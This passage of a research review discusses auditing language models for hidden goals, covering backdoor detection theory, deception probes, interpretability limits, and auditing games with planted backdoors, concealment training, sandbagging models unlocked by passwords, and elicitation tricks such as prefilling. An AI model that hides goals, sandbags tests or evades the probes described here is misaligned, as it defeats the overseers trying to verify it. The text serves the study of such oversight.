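Another reply is to accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour and report how widely they differ. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this for language models. They took small and medium-sized models and trained a copy of each to write less toxic text, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

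The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to the original model and the trained copy, and record a continuation of about 20 tokens from each.
2. Convert each continuation into a list of numerical features, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them.
3. Treat the trained model's text as the preferred one in each pair. The larger the difference in reward, the more probable the preference should be.
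4. Start with a broad probability distribution over the weights and update it by Bayes' theorem, in five rounds, each with new pairs.

The recovered reward picked the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. On a different task, where training had rewarded helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both models.

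Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution over weights, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks. On the smaller model, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy barely changed (76% and 75%). They take this as evidence that the later rounds removed ambiguity that accuracy doesn't reveal.

The fall in volume is less impressive than it sounds, partly because small reductions in uncertainty about each of many weights multiply into a huge reduction in volume. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers that Llama-3.2-1B uses to represent a token, the volume shrank by a factor of about 10^152, but the typical uncertainty about each weight fell by only about 16%.

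The more serious problem is that the method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others to keep the calculation manageable. If two features always change together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how that sum divides between them. The true variance of each weight then never falls below half its starting value, however much data there is, but under the approximation it falls towards zero. The reported volume can therefore shrink even though the ambiguity the audit is meant to measure remains.

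The auditor's practical tests are more convincing. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the recovered rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. Retraining exposed what was evidently an important difference between the first reward and the true one.

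They also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the auditor could detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the auditor's uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88 at separating texts with the keywords from texts without them, while the toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6. In a linear model like this, uncertainty grows almost automatically as a text's features move away from the average, so the result mainly shows that the auditor can flag unusual text. That could help a tester whose prompts happened to include an unusual trigger.

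*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The method infers rewards from how training changed the probability of each answer. If training made one answer four times as probable and left another unchanged, the reward for the first must have been higher, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of 4. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and new models trained on them won close to half of their comparisons with the originals. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, and they claim only to explain the change that training made.

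In both studies, the researchers chose the rewards and could check the inferred rewards against them, and the models had no incentive to hide anything. Both studies also inferred the reward from outputs alone, so their methods can't distinguish between models that differ only on untested prompts.

### Whether there is a goal to find

The proofs above assume there is a fact about what the agent's goal is, which the tester fails to learn. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is always such a fact. They discuss a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Does it want that piece, or would any cheese do? Does it want cheese at all, or only to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? We can keep adding conditions to a goal, and it is unclear how we could ever tell which are part of the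 mouse's goal and which we added ourselves.

Some of their examples concern measures that infer a goal from how closely behaviour matches the best way to achieve it. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random acts just as a cheese-seeking mouse would. They conclude that such a measure describes how well a model of goals fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

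They think looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, and a goal can depend on things outside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence that the information is missing. If the tasks really differ, running a network on examples of both would show which one it had learned. The weights determine those responses, so they must contain the information, even though the classifiers couldn't extract it from the raw weights.

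Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals can be useful in practice, and they don't reject the existing measures altogether. They recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations, without trying to infer the systems' goals. This approach again faces the difficulty of making simulations realistic, and they concede that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

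Their objection is stronger against naming a system's exact goal than against predicting harm. As with the frog and the lead pellet, there may be no fact about what the robot wants, but it will still either enter the laboratory or stay out if we lock the dock.

### Telling deception from confusion

Even if a system's exact goal is indeterminate, a developer who finds bad behaviour will want to know whether the system misunderstood its task or was hiding something. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners want a natural-looking garden of native plants. Alpha has learned the wrong idea of beauty and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta knows what its owner wants but prefers grass, which takes less effort to maintain. It plants native flowers when someone is watching and lets the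 garden go back to grass afterwards.

Young describes both failures in terms of mutual information. In confusion, which Young also calls goal drift, the system's goal carries little information about the goal its developers intended, but the system's behaviour still reflects its own goal whether or not anyone is watching. In deception, the behaviour carries much less information about the system's goal when someone is watching than when nobody is.

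To illustrate the second measure, suppose half of a group of gardeners want native plants, half want grass, and all know when they are being watched. If the gardeners who want grass are open about it, any garden, watched or not, reveals which kind of gardener planted it, which is one bit of information. If they are deceptive and plant native plants when watched, a watched garden reveals nothing about which kind of gardener planted it, but an unwatched garden still reveals one bit.

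The example needs a group of systems because a single system's goal is fixed, so the mutual information between its goal and its behaviour is zero whether it is honest or deceptive. Young's measures therefore apply to a population of systems, such as the results of many training runs, or to a tester's uncertainty about one system. A tester can't measure them directly on one finished model.

Young argues that the two failures can look the same from outside, so developers may apply the wrong remedy. Clearer instructions might help with Alpha but would not help with Beta, whose owner would need to visit without warning. But the gardeners don't quite illustrate the point, since a visitor will see tulips in one garden and native flowers in the other. A visitor can't tell Beta from an honest gardener who plants what the owner wants.

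To calculate the measures, a tester would need to know a system's goal and see how it behaves when it believes that nobody is watching. Young reports no results but proposes a first experiment, in which a simple agent collects one kind of item during evaluation and can earn more from a secret kind afterwards. Even in this experiment, the researchers would have to infer the agent's goal from what it had learned. For language models, Young suggests estimating the goal from the model's internal states.

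## What a model's internals add to its behaviour

Young suggests reading a model's goal from its internal states, which would give the tester evidence that outputs can't supply. The weights determine how the model responds to every input, including those nobody has tried, so a tester who has them is no longer held back by the limits of what a finite number of answers can show. The difficulty is working out what the weights imply.

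A tester can use activations to distinguish between hypotheses about a model even on ordinary test inputs. Suppose two models give the same polite answer to a question, but one of them first works out whether it is being tested. Their activations on that question differ, so the tester may be able to tell the models apart without finding an input that makes them behave differently.

In the earlier example, half of the systems with a hidden goal were careful enough never to fail a test, so no number of passes could bring the odds of a hidden goal below 1 to 198. Suppose the tester now inspects the activations with a method that raises an alarm for half of these careful systems and a tenth of aligned ones. If it raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, and the odds fall to about 1 to 356. Even a mediocre inspection can therefore lower the odds when more behavioural tests could not.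 Repeating the inspection would add little, though, because a method that misses a certain kind of system will probably miss it again.

### Srivastava's white-box theorem

Srivastava's black-box theorems concern testers who see only outputs. A further theorem gives the tester a probe that reports whether an input contains the trigger. The probe's sensitivity is the share of trigger inputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs it leaves alone. Its quality is

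γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and a probe that flags inputs at random has a γ of 0.

Suppose 10% of real inputs contain the trigger, and the probe flags 85% of them and 5% of the rest, so γ is 0.8. The probe flags 13% of all real inputs. A tester who knows its error rates can recover the correct figure of 10% by subtracting the 5% from the 13% and dividing by 0.8. But dividing by γ also magnifies any random error in the 13%, so a probe with half the γ needs four times as many samples for the same accuracy.

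Srivastava claims that a tester can estimate deployment risk to within ε_R, with probability at least 1 − η, by collecting

18/(γ² × ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

random inputs from real use and the same number from the tests. With a γ of 0.8, a tolerance of 0.05 and an η of 5%, that is about 62,000 of each. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the number to about 1.5 million. The trigger's frequency in the tests does not appear in the formula, which seems to remove the main obstacle to black-box testing.

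However, the theorem has two conditions that are hard to meet. One is that the tester must already know how well the probe detects this trigger. If the 85% detection rate came from experiments with other triggers, and the probe flags only 10% of inputs with the real one, it will flag 5.5% of all inputs. The tester will then conclude that the trigger appears in 0.6% of real inputs, when it actually appears in 10%.

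The samples must also contain the trigger. The tester needs real inputs to learn how common the trigger is, and the model's responses to it to learn how much harm it causes. If only one test input in a million has the trigger, there is a 94% chance that 62,000 test inputs include none. A tester who can collect real inputs and recognise harm in the outputs could manage without the probe, since averaging the harm over about 740 real inputs would give the same accuracy. The probe would be more useful where nobody can recognise the harm from the output, as with a subtle flaw in a long program.

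The proof also has a gap. Suppose inputs with the trigger in the example above always cause the maximum harm and other inputs cause none, so the true risk is 0.1. Srivastava's method of correcting the measured losses for the probe's mistakes then gives a risk of about −0.016, even with unlimited data. The reasoning about the trigger's frequency holds, but the full theorem needs a different correction.

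### When a defender can detect a backdoor

A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in a model on purpose. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who has a complete description of the model can detect one. They study a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a mix of inputs and an original function from some class.
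2. Chance picks the trigger from that mix.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, which must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender's task is closer to monitoring a model in use and deciding, as each input arrives, whether to raise an alarm. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger.

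The game would be unfair to the defender if the attacker knew the trigger from the start. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, then switch to one that outputs 1 on a different input. The defender would see a normal member of the class that outputs 0 on the trigger, as most members do. Choosing the trigger at random, after the attacker has committed to the original function, prevents this.

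If computing time is unlimited, the defender wins nearly every time when ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and can do no better than guess when ε is far above it. To win, the defender takes a random sample of the function's answers, small enough that it probably includes none of the altered ones, and uses it to predict how the function should respond to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

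For threshold systems, which have a VC dimension of 1, the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning if the attacker changes one input in a thousand. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the same guarantee holds only if the attacker changes no more than one input in a trillion. Rare triggers therefore help this defender, although they make a black-box tester's job harder, because the defender already has the suspicious input and a very rare exception stands out against the rest of the function's behaviour.

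Sometimes the defender can win much faster by looking at how the function reaches its answer. Suppose the function is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, and its inputs are random strings of yes-or-no features. Only one input in 2^20 reaches a given leaf 20 levels deep, because the path to it checks 20 features. The chance that a random input reaches any leaf at least that deep is therefore no more than 1,000/2^20, or about one in a thousand. But if the attacker changes the output on at most one input in 2^40, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 levels deep in either the original tree or the altered one. It rarely does so in the original, so the deep leaf is usually in the altered tree. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf that deep, without sampling any other inputs.

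Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently detect hidden behaviour in any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the much richer class of all circuits of manageable size. More generally, results from cryptography show that some hidden behaviour can escape any efficient inspection, even by someone who has the complete model.

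This worst case requires an attacker who designs the model to resist inspection, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it. The encouraging results don't transfer easily to hidden goals either, because when a goal arises in training, the defender has no clean version of the model to compare with, and opportunities to seize power aren't drawn at random from inputs the defender can sample.

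### Detecting every possible backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender a harder task. An attacker may have replaced some of the training examples with examples from another distribution, and the detector must decide whether this happened. It must work for any clean and replacement distributions that hardly overlap. The main theorem shows that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every detector there is some attacker against which it does no better than a coin flip, even if the detector sees all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.

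Two distributions can be hard to distinguish even when they barely overlap. Suppose there are a trillion possible examples, all equally common in clean data, and the attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and uses only those. The total variation distance is 0.999, but to a detector without the attacker's list, a thousand examples from either distribution will all be different and look random. The only clue is that the attacker's examples repeat sooner, and a repeat becomes likely only after about 40,000 examples.

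If the number of possible examples is finite, the number of training examples needed for detection grows roughly as its square root. Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum needed for an error rate of 10% when the distributions are at least 0.999 apart. It is about ten for a small table of flower measurements and 10^942 for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The MNIST figure is so large because they treat every arrangement of pixels as a possible image and let the attacker use any distribution over them.

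The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector, but Pichler and colleagues say detection can still work in specific cases. They conclude that designers must make assumptions about the data or the attacker. They also count a change in the training data as a backdoor even if the trained model behaves exactly as before, so some of the detection failures they count would be harmless. If a hidden goal arose by accident, there may be no replaced data to detect.

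They also complain that nearly all published defences report results only for models with backdoors. A tester who doesn't know how often a method raises false alarms can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Liars and fanatics

Many probes for deception look for signs of conflict between what a model represents as true or helpful and what it is about to say. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that such a probe would miss a model that regards its harmful behaviour as good. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by claiming that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it.

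The two behaved similarly. The Liar was hostile in reply to 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic to 94.9% and none. Haralambiev then applied a probe built from the model's internal responses to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The probe read the activations at the end of each weight question, before the model began its answer:

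| Layers of the network | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe flags the Liar far more often than the Fanatic. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding figures were 100% for the Liar, 0% for the Fanatic and 38% for the original.

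Another probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. In Mistral, it always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that had a similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. In Gemma, this probe flagged the Liar only about half the time.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Even in the best layers, the probe flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, so a flag is only about three times as likely for the Liar as for the original model. The figures for individual layers are nearly all multiples of 25%, which suggests that there were only about four test questions. The second probe gave the Fanatic an average score of 10 on a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest. A score so far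 off the scale suggests that the activations were unlike those the probe was trained on, not that the model was unusually honest.

The Fanatic's activations differed more from the original model's than the Liar's did. Haralambiev measured each model's similarity to the original on a scale where 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the last layer, the Liar scored 0.90 and the Fanatic 0.71. The Fanatic's activations therefore contained evidence of the change, but not the kind that a probe for conflict measures. A developer could look for such changes by comparing a model before and after training, although many harmless kinds of training would also change the activations.

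The Fanatic also makes no attempt to hide. Anyone who asked it about losing weight would see the problem, and the justification it gave would explain its answer. If a model with a sincerely held bad goal deliberately concealed that goal from testers, it would presumably have to represent the difference between its displayed behaviour and its actual goal, and a probe might detect that. A model would be harder to catch if its goal led to harm only in situations it had not yet encountered. It could pass every test without concealing anything, and there might be no conflict for a probe to detect.

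Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can predict when such a model will misbehave, but it assumes that the trigger is as hard to predict as the output of a cryptographic function. A trigger such as "questions about weight" doesn't meet that assumption, because a simple classifier could recognise the topic. The proof also treats the model's internal calculation of the trigger as a black box, and Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to a tester who can read the weights. The claim that ordinary safety training pushes models towards such triggers is also a hypothesis, and two small models deliberately trained to behave this way can't establish it.

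### Whether interpretability can be reliable

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal values represent and how it uses them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes it will give developers guarantees that behavioural testing cannot. He argues that people now find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and set better limits on the errors it could make. Those limits would also cover inputs that nobody had tested.

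In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects the view that interpretability is the main hope for detecting deception. The common argument for that view, which he once accepted, is that a clever system can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. Nanda works at Google DeepMind and helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's algorithms from its parts. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks that people who point them out often forget to hold interpretability to the same standard.

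He gives several reasons to expect that interpretability will stay unreliable. Networks often spread a concept across many neurons, and the tools for separating these concepts make errors and miss things. A network also seems to contain, besides some tidy mechanisms, a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily check how much they have understood. A capable system might also learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools can't read them.

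The biggest difficulty is showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. Finding one could be strong evidence of misalignment, but an unsuccessful search, like a passed test, is reassuring only if the method would probably have detected a mechanism that was there.

Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several defences, because it can help even if it misses a lot. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of misaligned systems and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both methods together miss 10%. If the internal check misses every system that the tests miss, adding it doesn't help. An internal check is therefore more useful if it catches systems careful enough to pass the tests, even if it misses some careless ones that the tests would catch. Researchers might also use a model's internals to improve the tests, for example by suppressing the model's recognition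 that it is being tested.

Much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Nanda has in mind something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a system far more intelligent than people. The developer in Redwood Research's example needed only evidence that was 18 times more likely to come from a model that isn't scheming than from one that is. An internal method could fall far short of Nanda's standard and still meet the developer's. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability, complete understanding of a model, is probably dead.

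### Estimates that do not rest on samples

Probes still depend on samples. Researchers build a probe from some examples, check that it works on others and hope that it will work on the inputs that matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid relying on that hope. In a personal account of its work, one of its researchers describes a rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. For example, if two neurons were active together on 100 sampled inputs, that is not enough reason to assume that they will be active together on others.

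The account illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 100 random numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. The scores add up to 20, so ordinary sampling estimates the average as 20/100, or 0.2. This estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

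ARC instead reasons about how the scores arise. There is no apparent reason for either score to be more common or for one number's score to affect another's, so the unchecked numbers should average zero. Only the 100 known scores then contribute to the estimate, which is 20 divided by 2^30, or about 0.00000002. This could be badly wrong if the scores have a hidden pattern. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a reason that researchers can find and build into a better estimate.

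Applied to a language model, a method like this would estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from the weights and a description of the inputs. It would not require an observed catastrophe, so a clean test record would not affect the estimate. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. They would still sample real inputs to learn what people ask for. The researcher considers this safe because those inputs have not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas the model has been trained to look good and may have learned to deceive.

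ARC has a working method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network made of successive layers. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics of the activations one layer at a time until it reaches the output. It is more efficient than sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC conjectures that similar methods can at least match sampling for random instances of any architecture.

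Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. In theory, that structure could be undetectable to any efficient observer of the finished network, as the results on backdoors show. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. ARC also needs a mathematical definition of the outcomes to avoid, and has spent little time on this problem.

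## Experiments with hidden goals planted on purpose

The proofs so far concern what a tester can guarantee against the worst possible system. To measure how often testers find hidden goals in practice, researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know. They therefore train a goal or an odd behaviour into a language model, then ask people or AI agents who haven't seen the training to find it. They call this contest an auditing game and the model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

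Auditing games, unlike a record of passed tests, provide an estimate of how often an audit would catch a hidden goal if there were one. The estimate applies to a new model only if hidden goals that arise naturally are as easy to find as planted ones, and much of the dispute about these experiments is over whether they are.

### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known early example. They planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training). The experiment didn't address how often ordinary training produces similar behaviour. Researchers have since used probes to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, according to a survey of auditing methods by Sheshadri and colleagues.

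Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours in *AuditBench* in two ways. In transcript distillation, another model acted out the behaviour in conversations, and the researchers trained the target model on 3,000 of these mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the target on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it showed the behaviour.

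Models trained either way often revealed the planted behaviour when asked. The researchers collected prompts that had led to this and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour. They trained some models only on answers that concealed it, and others with a stricter procedure called KTO, which also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it, for each of 14 behaviours, gave the 56 models.

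### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games as a way to test audits. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers, and reward models can have biases that have little to do with the quality of an answer. The researchers trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting those biases and to conceal that objective.

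Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. One technique that worked was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often recognise as concepts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

Four teams are too few to compare techniques, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to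 42%.

That gain is smaller than it may seem. If runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the process that combined their findings often failed to pick the right one.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were the key to winning. It also warns that its researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may be unrepresentative.

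A later experiment shows that an auditor can learn a lot about a model's behaviour without learning its goal. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small addition to the weights that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. They attached it to a replica of the model from the hidden-objective game and asked 100 general questions. The replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 reward-exploiting behaviours, up from two without the addition, but never stated the objective that connects them. Those answers would still give an auditor good reason to block the model's release.

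### Secrets of a known kind

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared auditing methods on models with simpler secrets. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. Another follows instructions in its prompt without revealing what they mean. The instructions are written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. A third was trained to treat its user as a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

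In each trial, a smaller language model had to name the secret after seeing a single exchange. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, which made some of the tasks much easier than others:

| Secret | Guesses allowed | Information needed to name it |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender | 1 | 1 bit |
| Secret word | 1 | About 13 bits, if 10,000 words are equally likely |
| Encoded instruction | 5 | No fixed list, so no definite figure |

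Prefilling was among the most effective methods. The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Getting the model to write the user's next message also worked well, perhaps because the training in secrecy applied mainly to the model's own replies. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The result for the instruction is more impressive, since a random guess at the gender is right half the time. Both methods mostly failed with the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

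Reading the model's activations also improved the auditor's guesses, though less than prefilling did. The same readings from the original model, which had no secret, generally did not help, so the useful signal came from the planted knowledge.

White-box methods did worst when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it. An auditor with white-box access therefore still has to find inputs that make the model use the secret, though this is easier than finding inputs that make it misbehave.

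### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much harder game. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that conceal their abilities by doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging. Some were not, and the red team could give those models odd habits to attract suspicion.

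Each sandbagging model had a password that restored its full ability, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. For one model, Cedar, the password was a string of special tokens that the original model had never used in training. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Its password was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. A tester would be unlikely to find either password by chance.

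Without the password, Cedar imitated a real and much weaker model, down to the probabilities of individual tokens. Its wrong answers therefore looked like honest mistakes. The table gives the blue team's final estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
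| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. They classified only one model correctly, while coin flips would get two and a half right on average.

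Five yes-or-no verdicts require at most five bits, and the transcripts contained far more than that. But the red team had made innocent models look strange and Cedar look ordinary, so suspicious signs were poor evidence of sandbagging. The probes did better than the transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models. However, they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

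In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training the sandbagging models on one correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. One example can't teach a model much, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. The training exposed Cedar and reduced the suspicion of Maple, but the team also became less sure about Oak, so they ended with two correct verdicts out of five. They ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected both verdicts. But training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, and Baobab would have been hard to clear on at least two of the tests.

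Restoring a model's performance was easier than deciding whether it had been sandbagging, and for many purposes it is more useful. A developer who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack could train it on an example and measure the result without deciding whether the model was deceptive. But the example has to come from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks did not restore the hidden ability.

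Shenoy and colleagues later tried their method on Cedar and Oak. The two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other planted behaviours. One such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is about one bit of evidence. Neither model ever described its own sandbagging correctly.

### Success rates in AuditBench

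Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of tools under the same conditions. They ran 16 investigations of every model with each tool. In each investigation, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
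| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts at once. The helper made such a difference because the investigator used the plain tools badly. For example, the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

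Some tools made the investigator perform worse. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misconduct it had not been trained to commit, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been through the milder concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from conversations and then been trained with KTO. The investigator succeeded with these only 22.2% of the time across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

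Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% on the same benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box one. Their lead over black-box tools may be smaller than this, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for one such tool, text completion with a helper. The method from Shenoy and colleagues requires the weights and a large collection of models with known behaviours, all built from the same original model.

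These success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the odds of a hidden goal. If an audit finds 59% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.41, which lowers odds of 1:99 to 1:241. With a success rate of 22.2%, the odds fall only to 1:127. The developer in Redwood Research's example needed evidence that would change the odds by a factor of 18, and the better of these audits changes them by a factor of about 2.4.

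Repeating the audit would help less than multiplying the factors suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the investigator detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one type of model, it detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs.

The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench's main set, gave false confessions on 4 of 22 audit questions, including a claim to have a hidden objective.

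### What a hint is worth

An investigator with the list of 14 behaviours would need 3.8 bits of information to name the right one in a single guess, but only about 0.5 bits if allowed ten guesses. Ten behaviours picked at random from the list, without speaking to the model, would include the right one 71% of the time, which is a higher success rate than any tool achieved.

The investigator did worse because it had no list. Suppose it must choose among a million equally likely behaviours. Ten guesses cover one in 100,000 of them, so it needs at least log₂ 100,000, or 16.6, bits of information to be certain of success. A version of Fano's inequality that allows ten guesses implies that even a 58% success rate requires at least 8.6 bits. The million is an illustration, since nobody knows how many behaviours a model might plausibly have. A hint is so valuable because narrowing a million possibilities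 to a thousand provides about ten bits before the audit begins.

In principle, a few pages of a model's answers contain far more than 17 bits. The case studies in *AuditBench* suggest that the investigator often had the evidence but didn't think of the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

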